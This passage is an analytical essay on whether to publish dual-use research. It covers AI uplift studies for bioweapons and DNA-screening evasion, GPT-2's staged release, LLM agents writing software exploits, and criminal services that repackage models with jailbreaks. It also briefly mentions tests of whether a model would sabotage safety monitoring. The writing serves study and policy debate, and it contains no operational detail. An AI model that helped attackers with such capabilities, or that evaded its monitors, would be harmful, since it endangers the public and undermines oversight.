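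Publishing can also reveal a threat that defenders have underestimated. In 2001 an Australian team reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and some people thought the team should not have published the result. The Australian government considered publication safer, partly because another group might otherwise make a similar virus by accident. Some experts credited the paper with showing that vaccines alone might not be enough against a modified smallpox virus, and with prompting work on drugs.

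Crawford and colleagues extend this argument to whole areas of research. If defenders avoid discussing a dangerous scenario, they will not prepare for it, but attackers may think of it anyway. Politicians may not fund defences against a risk the public does not know about, and talented people may stay away from a field that looks empty. The overall claim is that silence leaves defenders with the wrong priorities, because money and effort go to the threats people are willing to discuss.

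Gregory Lewis, the lead author of the 2018 paper, partly disagreed in the comments. Lewis thought people in biosecurity often stay quiet for other reasons, such as political sensitivity, and that the existing field covers the subject fairly competently. Measures that protect against small outbreaks, such as better disease surveillance, also tend to protect against catastrophic ones. If so, defenders can prepare fairly well without a detailed public list of threats. This reply is convincing for general defences but less so for specific ones, since disease surveillance will not show in advance that a particular antitoxin fails.

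It is hard to say how often secrecy leads to wrong priorities. Most of the forum post's examples are invented, and the real ones involve secrets that eventually came out. Outsiders cannot study whether keeping a secret was wise if they never learn of it.

Secrecy is also less useful against sophisticated attackers than unsophisticated ones. Lewis and colleagues suggest that easily discovered information can be shared widely if the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated groups, which probably know it already or could find it. Publicising the same information is riskier if there are many unsophisticated attackers, because many of them could not have found it alone. It therefore matters how much AI helps people with little training, because a model that reliably explained what a novice could not work out alone would weaken the protection secrecy gives.

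Even warning about a threat can be hazardous. Lewis and colleagues cite a report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Trying to suppress information that people have already heard about can also draw more attention to it.

### A drug-discovery model and 40,000 molecules

Much of the public evidence about AI and these weapons comes from demonstrations whose details outsiders cannot see. One of the best known began when Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, which works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to talk about how others could misuse its technology. The company used AI to design possible drugs, and its software normally avoided molecules likely to be toxic. For the talk, the researchers made it look for them instead.

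Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 that their software had generated 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's threshold in less than six hours. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons that were not in the training data, as well as new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic than VX.

The rediscovery of VX is good evidence that the software was searching in the right area. But the team did not make or test any of the molecules, so the toxicity figures are only predictions. Urbina told Chemistry World that there would obviously be false positives. The list would contain about 400 new poisons if one new molecule in a hundred were as toxic as predicted, but only about four if the rate were one in ten thousand. The article does not provide a way to tell which rate is more accurate.

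The team withheld details of its approach, though the reviewers could see them. In a later talk, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the company's chief executive, Ekins, recalls that Spiez approved the article before the team submitted it. The editor and reviewers then cut more details from the version the team had already censored. Publication took five months and happened by accident, before anyone had told the team.

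These omissions made misuse harder, but they also made it harder to judge how much skill the work had required. Readers knew that the software was similar to freely available programs and that the run took a few hours, but not how much the result depended on the company's decades of experience. That experience would matter more than the number of molecules to someone assessing what a novice could do.

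Readers reached very different conclusions. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, said that anyone unfamiliar with recent AI drug discovery would be "unpleasantly surprised". In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already had enough of them. This last point matters whatever the false-positive rate, because VX is already deadly in tiny amounts, and a more toxic molecule adds little if an attacker's main difficulty is making and delivering a chemical weapon.

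In the talk, Ekins says the paper led to contacts with the White House, the FBI and chemical weapons experts, and to coverage in more than a dozen news outlets. Ekins still ends the talk by asking whether the paper should have been published.

### Public evidence and private tests

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, is the best-known case for scepticism about public claims that AI raises biological risk. It reviewed research on whether chatbots could help people find information and plan an attack, and whether specialised biological tools could help them design something harmful. Peppin and colleagues found that the studies were at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency, and concluded that the available literature did not suggest an immediate risk from the AI of the time. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI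 developer with an interest in the answer, but others were academics, and the early uplift studies do fit their conclusion.

Some developers' own tests gave more cause for concern. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using its Claude Opus 4 model without the usual safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. The company said it could not rule out the need for stronger protections and applied them. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

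Developers publish scores like these but withhold most of the tasks, answers and grading criteria, because a good answer could help an attacker. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a score of 63% means that the plans were nearly workable or that they covered most of the headings but left out an essential step. Developers could make the results more informative without publishing any plans, for example by letting independent experts check whether a higher score corresponds to a better chance of success. Some companies now give outside evaluators more access, but the public still depends on the evaluators' summaries.

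Peppin and colleagues asked whether public evidence demonstrates a large risk, while the developers asked whether they could rule one out. The answer to both questions can be no when nobody has measured the risk well, so the two sides disagree less than it appears. They still disagree about what to do in the meantime. A developer may reasonably add safeguards because a large risk is possible, but an assessor who treats those safeguards as proof of danger goes beyond the evidence.

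### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Written tests leave out the physical work, which may be the hardest part. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in a Massachusetts laboratory from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together simulated producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and received no instruction except in safety. Graders did not know which group each person was in.

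The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four did so with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that AI made people less likely to succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate, so the result is also compatible with a substantial benefit.

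The trial was too small to settle the question because so few people succeeded. Experts surveyed beforehand had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, although the difference could have been chance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, which they had specified in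 advance.

AI models had already outscored experts on some written biology tests, but novices who used them did not have similar success. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and novices have trouble recognising such mistakes. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. An assessor who has seen only the written tests could easily overestimate AI's help, as the group without it did.

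The trial could also understate the risk. The models date from mid-2025, and those available in December 2026 are much more capable. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded a picture for it to analyse. A determined attacker might have more time or some scientific training. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attack. The laboratory was already equipped and stocked, while a real attacker would have to obtain everything, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one working process.

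Other recent studies use only computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people from non-scientific backgrounds for written and multiple-choice tests and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience for longer coding tasks. Most of the second group completed only one task each. Such studies are cheaper and can keep up with new models, but after the laboratory trial, even a large improvement on a computer-based test would be weak evidence that novices could do the physical work.

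The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, so it is probably the study whose results Bengio and colleagues were still waiting for. An outsider who took the lack of published results as a sign of something alarming would have been wrong. The results appeared six months after the experiment ended, once an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts had considered the risks and approved publication. Such delays will be normal if every study needs this kind of review.

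### Protein design and tiered access

In 2012 the US government wanted to share the H5N1 details with selected people but could not find a way to do it. A 2025 paper in *Science* tried to solve this problem with tiered access, which gives sensitive data or methods only to vetted people, with more detail at higher levels of vetting.

The paper was about companies that make DNA to order. Many of them check orders with software that looks for sequences linked to known dangerous proteins or pathogens. This is a good place for a check because anyone who designs a protein on a computer needs to get the DNA made before the design can do anything (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*). But AI can now design altered proteins that look different enough from the originals that the screening software might not recognise them.

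In 2023, Microsoft researchers began testing whether altered versions of the poison ricin could pass DNA companies' checks. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that they generated the versions with the protein designer David Baker, and that virtually all of them passed the checks at four companies. When the researchers brought a paper on the results to a workshop that October, Greg McKelvey, then responsible for biosecurity at the US National Security Council, advised them not to distribute it.

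Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues spent two years working with DNA companies and the makers of screening software to fix a flaw that had let thousands of altered sequences through. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reported both the flaw and the fix. The updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous altered sequences, according to GlobalSpec, a trade publication.

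This was much like coordinated disclosure of a software flaw, but it took two years instead of a few months. Publishing was possible because the software's makers could fix the weakness with an update, an option the H5N1 researchers did not have.

The public paper describes the weakness, the general approach and the overall results. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the altered sequences and the more sensitive code, and sorts them into tiers by hazard. Applicants have to say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to give them access. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty not to pass the material on. Under the arrangement, IBBIS can release material that is no longer dangerous, and another organisation would take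 over if IBBIS closed.

This improves on the choice the H5N1 board faced, because qualified researchers can check the work without everyone seeing it. It also names the people who decide, unlike many informal decisions to withhold results. But one of the paper's authors, Tessa Alexanian, worked for IBBIS, so the organisation that controls access is not fully independent of the research. And if an approved reader finds a serious error, the agreement may limit how much of the evidence they can publish, in which case the public would have to trust the reader as well as the authors.

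Even people without access know that AI-designed sequences got past several screening programs, that updates fixed most of the problem and that some sequences still escape detection. Experts who reviewed the study for the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, said it will be harder to recognise dangerous artificial proteins that nobody has yet described.

The 97% figure is less informative about how many dangerous orders companies would stop, because it applies to the updated software, and some companies may not use that software or screen at all. If updated screening covered 80% of orders, for example, it would catch about 78% of the dangerous sequences overall. Esvelt (2018) wrote in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that the screening system of the time did not cover most DNA companies. Coverage has remained a concern in the United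 States. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that a new federal policy applies only to federally funded science, and it wants Congress to cover everyone else.

The study also does not show whether the altered proteins would have worked, because the researchers designed them on a computer and did not make them. If most of the sequences that still escape are too different from the originals to be toxic, the 3% figure overstates the remaining gap. Access to the highest tier would let an assessor examine those sequences, but would not show whether the proteins are harmful.

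## Publication norms in machine learning

Machine learning has no settled equivalent of the 90-day disclosure deadline for software flaws or the expert review that delayed the H5N1 papers. Researchers who publish attacks on language models rarely report having warned anyone first, while a few companies withhold whole models because they fear misuse. A withheld model, unlike a withheld paper, can produce attacks that its developer has not yet seen.

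### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages and could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent writing. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

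OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May it settled on a staged release, publishing successively larger versions and looking for misuse between releases. Meanwhile, selected researchers studied the largest versions privately.

| 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Share of full size | What OpenAI reported at the time |
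|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Some researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many groups could already train a model of about this ability |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

Some of the research done during this period was worrying. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times, although a person had helped select the GPT-2 articles. Another team showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

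OpenAI's detection software caught about 95% of the full model's text, but that rate is less useful when people write most of the text being checked. Suppose a website receives a million reviews, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the software also wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It would catch 9,500 fakes and flag 49,500 genuine reviews, so about five out of six flagged reviews would be by people. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

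In November OpenAI said it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no evidence that anyone had done so. This is weak evidence about the full model, because the public had only had smaller versions until then. Spammers also have no reason to say which program wrote their messages, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Even if there was little misuse, an outsider could not tell whether the delay had prevented more or the model had never been very dangerous.

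### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

People arguing about GPT-2's release borrowed heavily from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. One of them criticised OpenAI's delay of several months because delays for software flaws often last only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, questioned whether lessons from software apply to AI and set out the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders.

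One factor is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession". They reject another argument researchers often make for publishing, that another team will soon publish the same result. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make, because otherwise each of ten teams could publish on the grounds that the other nine were about to.

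Attackers also have to find a publication and understand it before they can use it, and they may need money or skills that it does not supply. Defensive research can help them too, because a description of how a detection system works can make the system easier to evade.

A publication makes the most difference to attackers who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Which attackers these are depends on what researchers release. A new scientific idea helps strong teams that narrowly missed discovering it, code helps weaker teams, and a trained model helps people who cannot afford to train their own.

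How much publishing an attack helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the problem, whether they can use the information, and how many more people will start working on a solution. It also depends on whether a good solution exists and how hard it is to distribute. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand in every building. By contrast, a software maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it out over the internet.

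Shevlane and Dafoe's AI examples include a 2019 fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe focus on how hard this is to defend against, but the other factors also apply.

| Factor | Applied to publishing voice-imitation software |
|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Most fraudsters could not invent it, but they could share a copy |
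| Can attackers use it? | Few could work from a paper alone, but many could run a finished program |
| Did defenders already know? | Large technology companies probably did, but an accounts clerk probably did not |
| Will more people work on a defence? | Researchers may build better detectors |
| Does a good defence exist? | Staff can call back on a known number, but detectors make mistakes |
| Can the defence spread? | Every company has to change its own habits |

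Shevlane and Dafoe expected openness to improve security less in AI than in software, mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as recognising people by voice, that a software update can't change. Attackers can train their systems to evade detectors, and checking every phone call could require surveillance and cause false alarms. Defenders are also often large technology companies that could have made the discovery themselves, so they may learn little from publication.

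They tentatively concluded that publishing would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They did not weigh the other benefits of open research, such as scientific progress and economic growth, which could still make publication worthwhile.

### How the framework has held up

The contrast Shevlane and Dafoe drew between software and AI research in 2020 has weakened. They argued that openness suits software better because fixes are quick to write and easy to spread. But a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI can now turn that information into an attack faster than most people install the fix.

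Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 21 security fixes for the core of Microsoft Windows. The model built eight complete exploits for an average of about $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to deliver a fix to 90% of an organisation's devices, and forces restarts only on day 11. The model would have finished all eight exploits before any of the devices received the update. By comparison, a 2020 analysis of 25 flaws found that attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

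Anthropic was testing its own model, and a real attacker would also have to find targets and avoid detection. Even so, the results suggest that publishing a software fix is riskier than it was in 2020. This added risk, rather than any drop in the risk of publishing AI research, has narrowed the difference between AI and software.

The idea of a Goldilocks zone has held up better, although AI has moved its boundaries. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Such a model might let people make use of a published fix when they could not have before. At the upper end of the zone, more attackers could find a flaw without anyone publishing it, because different AI tools often find the same flaws.

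Some evidence also supports the claim about social habits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s most confident conclusions about AI's contribution to real attacks concerned phishing and deepfakes, which exploit people's trust in familiar voices and well-written messages. But this does not show that published research was responsible, because criminals can also use commercial products.

### Fang and colleagues' withheld prompt

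A partly published result can leave experts unable to agree on what happened. In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested whether AI agents could exploit publicly known flaws that some users had not yet fixed (*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*). They chose 15 open-source software flaws that they could reproduce, then gave an agent a description of each flaw and access to tools, including web search.

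With OpenAI's GPT-4 as its model, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, or 87%. That headline figure is based on five attempts at each flaw, and single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. Which rate matters more to an attacker depends on whether failed attempts would raise an alarm. Without the descriptions, the agent exploited only one flaw. Nine other models exploited none even with the descriptions.

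With only 15 flaws, 13 successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 60% to 98%, even if the flaws had been selected at random. They were not, and flaws that are easy to reproduce may also be easy to exploit.

Fang and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing, and OpenAI asked them not to release their prompts. They withheld the prompt from the public version but offered it on request. They also wrote that the whole agent took only 91 lines of code.

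In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, the security researcher Rohlf (2024) objected that the agent might have looked up published exploits. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, all simple and all linked from the official vulnerability database. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits included. Without the agent's code or outputs, nobody could check whether it had written its exploits or copied them.

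Removing the description cut the agent's success rate from 87% to 7%, but this does not show whether the agent had been devising exploits or finding them online. Without the description, the agent had to find the flaw itself, and it also lacked the words it would have needed to search for an exploit. A better test would have kept the description and turned off web search. A list of the pages the agent visited would also have helped, and would probably have been less useful to an attacker than the prompt.

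The two explanations have different consequences for a threat assessment. If the agent was copying, it made existing attacks cheaper to run but was little help against a flaw with no public exploit. If it was writing its own exploits, attackers no longer had to wait for somebody to publish one. Rohlf accepted that GPT-4 was useful for automation but thought the paper could encourage a false belief that AI models are dangerous for cybersecurity. Rohlf also doubted that releasing the material would have put anyone at risk.

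Fang and colleagues wrote that it was hard to say why another team's agent had apparently done much worse than theirs, because that team had not released its details. They guessed that the main reason for the difference was the prompt, which was the part of their own work that they withheld.

### What later tests established

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan avoided Rohlf's objection by using a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. No public exploit existed, so the two AI agents had to develop their own. They solved most of the challenges in less than an hour each. Heelan published the code, a detailed write-up and the raw data from the runs, so others can check how the agents did it.

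Larger benchmarks have since replaced samples like the 15 flaws Fang and colleagues used. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes CyberGym, which contains 1,507 past flaws. Models get a description of each flaw and have to make the program crash. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, did this for 74% of them. By June 2026, Epoch AI suspected that the best models were close to the highest score the test allows.

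A crash can be much less serious than letting an attacker take control, so newer benchmarks require more than a crash. ExploitGym contains 898 software flaws, and a model succeeds only if it can run code of its choice on the target. Epoch AI reports an estimate that this is possible for only 60–70% of the flaws. On that estimate, a raw score of 50% would mean that the model had exploited most of the exploitable flaws. ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in one browser component, publishes full records of its runs, but these leave out the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners. Outsiders therefore have less evidence about one of the models that matter most.

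In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the models had no internet access, and the Windows flaws dated from after the models' training data ended. Together with Heelan's experiment, this is good evidence that by 2026 AI models could write exploits without copying them, but it does not show that GPT-4 could do so in 2024. Rohlf may have been right about GPT-4, but the objection soon stopped being a good reason not to worry.

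### Ethics practice in language-model security papers

Fang and colleagues at least explained what they had withheld and whom they had told. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues found that such explanations were uncommon in research on language model security. Their survey, *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, covered 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 and appeared in July 2025 in *TACL*, a leading language technology journal.

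| What Lent and colleagues looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Papers with no discussion of ethics | 41 of 80 |
| Papers that mention possible misuse | 37% |
| Papers that say they used coordinated disclosure | 0 |
| Papers without usable public code | 36% |

Computer security papers mention disclosure much more often. The extended version of *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, a 2025 review, reports that 257 of 1,154 papers (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. At that rate, about 18 of the 80 language-model papers would have mentioned it.

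The comparison is rough because neither collection consists only of papers that found new flaws. Many of the language-model papers described attacks on older, freely available models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, and some were about defences. Researchers may also have warned a developer without mentioning it in their papers. Outside the sample, Lent and colleagues found a team that reported a flaw to OpenAI and published only after the company had responded.

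Coordinated disclosure is also harder when the flaw is in a model. A developer may have to retrain the model at great expense, and the developer of an open model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. This supports Shevlane and Dafoe's expectation that fixes will often be harder in AI, though the difficulty here is technical rather than social.

Researchers disagreed about whether their work could do harm. Some wrote that nobody could misuse a defence, while others pointed out that attackers could study one to get around it. Lent and colleagues recommend contacting those affected 60 to 90 days before publication and releasing the code or explaining why not. They argue that attackers will make time to rebuild an attack from a paper, while busy defenders may not.

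The survey suggests that researchers seldom delay publishing attacks on language models, so the published record of these attacks may be fairly up to date. But more than a third of the papers have no usable code, which makes their results harder to check. Unless the researchers explain the omission, readers cannot tell whether it was a precaution or an oversight.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to a limited set of partners through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that their greatest concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. The blogger Zvi compared the decision to limit access with GPT-2's release in *Claude Mythos*, but noted that OpenAI had acted out of general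 caution while Anthropic had a specific danger in mind.

Anthropic published a lot of evidence about what the model could do. Carlini and colleagues reported that it produced 181 working exploits for flaws in part of the Firefox browser, in an experiment where Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In another test, it took full control of ten fully patched programs, while two earlier models took control of none. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

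Carlini and colleagues also gave some information about failed searches. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Reporting only the successful run would have made finding such a flaw seem hundreds of times cheaper than it was.

Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because the software's makers had not yet fixed them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published a cryptographic hash for some of the withheld documents. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the code. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can compare its hash with the published one to check that the company has not altered the document since April.

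The hashes prove that certain documents existed, but not that the flaws they describe are real or serious. However, Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. It set no such deadline for the cryptographic findings that it and OpenAI withheld later in the year.

The number of serious flaws the model found is also uncertain. Human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if this rate held for the remaining reports, the model had found more than a thousand further critical flaws. But the company sent its reviewers the most serious-looking reports first, so the other reports may be less reliable.

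Outside evidence supports part of Anthropic's account. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Some scores that people cited to argue that Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came from an early version much weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received.

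Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the tools already used on curl.

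An assessor who had seen only Anthropic's examples could therefore have overestimated the advance in finding flaws, while relying only on the early comparisons with GPT-5.5 would have led an assessor to underestimate the advance in exploiting flaws.

### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September Google said it would give only a limited group access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, for now, as AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Some evidence of what the model could do came from the security company Wiz, which had used it in August.

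Willison (2026) reproduces Wiz's timeline. On 19 August, Wiz's researchers found a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Within two days they had confirmed that it let outsiders run their own code, without logging in, on sites built with Drupal or WordPress. They reported it on 24 August, and the details became public on 21 October, when the fix came out.

This shows that Argon was involved in a serious discovery, but not how much it contributed. Wiz also used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a system of its own, and the timeline does not show which of the three did what. If GPT-5.6 Sol could have found the flaw by itself, withholding Argon would not have kept this attack from anyone who had GPT-5.6 Sol. To find out, someone would have to repeat the search with each model separately.

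Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. This is reassuring about the model's behavior but does not show how much the model would help an attacker.

### Does restricting models harm defenders?

Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that limiting access to powerful models mostly hurts defenders. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software, so they can use AI to check it before release. Skilled attackers gain less because they can already break into almost any organisation.

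Saxe also thinks restriction does little to stop attackers, because they are unlikely to rely on closed models, where the developer can watch and block them, and open models are only a few months behind. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that some open models were already finding flaws about as well as Mythos. Saxe would make closed models widely available and monitor them for abuse. Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open models, partly so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese ones.

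The best reply is that defenders need time more than they need better tools for finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues agree with Saxe that powerful models will eventually favour defenders, but they think careless releases could benefit attackers first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Giving everyone the model would help attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but organisations would still need to test fixes and restart their machines.

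Suppose an organisation takes 11 days to install a fix. It is safe if attackers need 30 days to turn that fix into an exploit, but if AI lets them do it in one day, the organisation is exposed for 10 days, however good its own AI tools are at finding flaws. Hospitals and factories may be exposed for much longer, because they can often update equipment only during planned maintenance.

This reply supports a delay but not a permanent restriction. If open models catch up in a few months, the head start will have been worthwhile only if Anthropic's partners used it to fix their software. The case for delay is also stronger for writing exploits, where Mythos Preview had a clear lead, than for finding flaws, where other models were already good.

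Saxe's other main evidence in July was that attackers had not transformed their operations, even though AI tools for deceiving people had been available for years. This evidence came partly from AI developers' reports of misuse. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn makes the lack of a crisis in July less reassuring. But the attackers mostly used well-known weaknesses of the kind Saxe had urged defenders to fix, including outdated software and accounts without a second login check.

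## What studies of criminal markets reveal

Many criminals buy tools, ask for advice and complain about bad purchases on online forums that researchers can read. These posts provide evidence about which AI tools criminals use, what they pay and whether the tools are any good, which academic papers on attacks mostly lack. Studies with data up to mid-2026 found a lot of interest in AI but little change in what most criminals could do. AI-assisted attacks rose markedly that autumn.

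### How researchers study a forum

Researchers start by choosing forums. Some are open to anyone and full of beginners, while others admit only people existing members have vetted. The researchers, or a company that monitors criminal forums for its clients, save the posts automatically and search them for words such as "GPT" or "Claude". Most matches have little to do with AI-enabled crime, so people or AI models sort through them. Somebody then reads the remaining posts, and in a few studies the researchers also buy products and test them.

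How researchers sort the data can change their conclusions. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts for AI-related words. They found 97,895 matching discussion threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. They took some samples at random and some by topic, and used an AI model to pick out threads about "vibe coding", which means getting AI to write software from plain-language instructions.

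The AI model's selection contained longer and more relevant-looking threads, but Hughes and colleagues say it would have been "wholly misleading" by itself. It was full of people discussing code because that was what the researchers had asked for. The other samples included much more common uses of AI that the model's selection had missed entirely.

Individual boasts are weak evidence that a tool works, so Hughes and colleagues also looked for the guides, add-ons and paid help that usually appear on forums once criminals find something useful.

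### Malla: buying and testing criminal AI services

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic study of criminal services built on language models. They searched nine underground markets and forums and collected 13,353 listings posted between 30 November 2022 and 12 October 2023. Only 25 of these listings, from 11 sellers, advertised an AI service for crime. They covered 14 services, including WormGPT and FraudGPT.

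Lin and colleagues also searched Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where people can publish chatbots, and found 198 that would produce malicious material, most of the study's total of 212. The team looked for them with software that detects "not safe for work" text, then counted a chatbot if at least one of its three answers to a malicious request was usable. Some of the 198 may have been made for sexual role-play rather than cybercrime.

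The team bought seven of the 14 services and obtained two more as free samples. It sent the services and the chatbots malicious requests copied from the sellers' advertisements, and collected 27,837 pairs of prompts and responses.

Lin and colleagues worked out which AI models some of the services used by reading their code or watching their network traffic. For three others, they trained a program to recognise which model had written a response, and about 87% of its attributions were correct in tests. Six of the seven services they identified ran on OpenAI's models. The seventh used a version of Meta's Llama 2 with its restrictions removed. The sellers had mostly repackaged other people's AI, often adding a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.

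This made the services fragile. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, three of the services stopped working. By March only four of the nine still worked, yet 24 of the 25 listings were still online. Anyone counting listings would have greatly overestimated what criminals could buy.

The products were not very good either. Lin and colleagues asked the services for programs that would exploit two known software flaws. Of the 50 programs they received, 22 could run and none worked. They also showed 83 people phishing emails without the senders' addresses. The participants recognised 78% of the emails written by criminal AI tools, compared with 69% of older phishing emails that people had presumably written.

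Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and performed badly, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and did much better. The most expensive service cost $199 a month, so two months' subscription cost about as much as a conventional computer worm on sale at the time.

WormGPT's two known cryptocurrency addresses received $28,325 in less than two months. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT but never received access. The revenue is good evidence that people wanted such a tool but very weak evidence that they used it to attack anyone.

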